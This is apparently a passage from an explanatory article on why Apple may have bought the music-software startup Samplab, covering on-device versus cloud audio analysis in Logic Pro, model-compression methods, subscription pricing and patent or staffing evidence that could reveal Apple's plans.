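Samplab analysed its customers' recordings on its own servers, while Stem Splitter runs on the user's device. Stem Splitter requires a Mac or iPad with an M1 chip or later, a condition that Apple's *Logic Pro User Guide for iPad* repeats. If Apple wanted Samplab's editor to work like the rest of Logic, it would have to run the analysis on those machines.

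The program has to analyse a recording only once before the user can move notes freely, so a wait of a minute or two would be tolerable. A four-minute song would take about a minute at the speed Chou and colleagues reported for their research system NoteSep on a data-centre processor. If a laptop were five times slower, it would take about five minutes. Studio-quality sound, which NoteSep doesn't handle, would take longer.

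Developers have several ways to shrink a network:

- They can store its numbers less precisely. A network with 100 million parameters, to take an invented figure, needs 400 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter and 100 megabytes at 8 bits.
- They can train a smaller network to imitate the large one, which usually costs some accuracy.
- They can process a song in short overlapping pieces, so that it never has to fit into memory all at once. The pieces then have to join without audible seams.

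Each of these can introduce small errors, and note editing is sensitive to them. Apple's notes for Logic 11.2.1 mention a fix for Stem Splitter, which had been introducing a timing shift with 48 kHz files, recordings with 48,000 measurements per second. A slight delay hardly matters when someone listens to a stem alone. But in an editor that subtracts the old note, as Melodyne does, a delay leaves part of that note behind. For a tone of frequency f and a delay of τ seconds, the share of its amplitude that survives the subtraction is

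2 · sin(π · f · τ)

At 48 kHz, a delay of one measurement leaves about 10 percent of the 784 Hz overtone from the C major example and about 64 percent of a tone at 5,000 Hz, so the old note would remain audible as a thin, bright sound.

Apple could also keep the analysis on a server, but that would affect who gets the feature. Every analysis costs the operator a little money. Samplab covered this with monthly fees, whereas Apple has long sold Logic for a single payment, $199.99 in May 2025. One way around this is to reserve the feature for subscribers. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *«Creator Studio»-Updates* that Apple did this with the new AI assistant in Logic Pro 13, although buyers of the one-time version did get the new drum separation. Apple also warns that usage limits may apply to the assistant. Patrick notes that Apple hasn't explained how much of the assistant's processing happens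 in the cloud, so server costs are a plausible but unconfirmed reason for these restrictions.

If Apple added a chord editor to Logic for subscribers only, the editor might be running on Apple's servers, but Apple could equally have restricted it to make the subscription more attractive.

### Other reasons for the deal

Apple may have wanted the founders more than the editor. Fritsche and Hutter had spent about six years building machine-learning tools for music and turning them into a product. Apple has other work for engineers with that background. Logic Pro 13 has a new sound browser that detects the tempo and key of a user's samples and finds similar ones, and a feature called Studio Sound removes background noise from voice recordings. Both require expertise in analysing recorded sound, even though neither needs a chord editor. Apple's deals with Q.ai and Huxe the same year also suggest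 that its interest in audio extends beyond Logic.

Apple may also have wanted patents to keep rivals from copying a future feature, though there is no sign that Samplab had any. A very small software company might well have kept its method secret, since a patent application has to describe the invention publicly.

Apple seems less likely to use Samplab's data. Samplab's servers received recordings from its customers, and these could help train a network. But many of them would have been samples from other people's music, so using them would be legally risky, and Apple could get training material more safely by licensing recordings or making its own. Training on customers' recordings would also fit poorly with Apple's promise never to use Logic projects or assistant prompts to train models.

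The technology could also go into other products. Apple Music has a karaoke feature that turns down the vocals, and Final Cut Pro users often need to fit music to a video. Stem separation helps with both, but Apple already has its own. Changing single notes is mainly useful to people who make music, so Logic seems a more likely place for it, or GarageBand if Apple wanted to offer beginners a simplified version.

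Keeping Samplab from rivals looks more like a side effect of Apple's purchase than a motive for it. Users of Ableton Live and FL Studio lost the plugin in September, and Emagic's Windows customers had a similar experience in 2002. But Samplab was too small for its closure to do much damage to Ableton, whose customers can still buy Melodyne.

Finally, Apple may never use the technology visibly. It may cancel the project, or its engineers may decide that their own approach works better. The artifacts that reviewers heard on guitars would be a good reason to start again.

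Of these explanations, a future feature in Logic and the hiring of the founders are the most convincing, and they fit together well.

### Evidence that could settle it

New release notes for Logic are the easiest place to look for evidence. A tool for editing notes inside recorded chords would make the common guess much more likely to be right but wouldn't prove it, because Apple could have developed the tool itself or built on published research such as NoteSep. A familiar name would help identify the source, as it did with Auto Sampler, and few people would doubt the origin of an Apple tool called Resynthesizer.

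Patent records could provide a more direct link. A company that buys a patent usually registers the transfer with the patent office, so a search for Samplab GmbH as the previous owner could reveal a sale to Apple. Later applications from Apple might name Fritsche or Hutter as inventors and describe what they were working on. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so an application that Apple first filed in July 2026 would appear around January 2028.

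Staff profiles might give an answer sooner. If the founders listed jobs on Apple's Logic team, that would support the guess, while jobs in speech or headphones would weaken it. The LinkedIn profiles that 杨 cited don't show what the founders would do at Apple.
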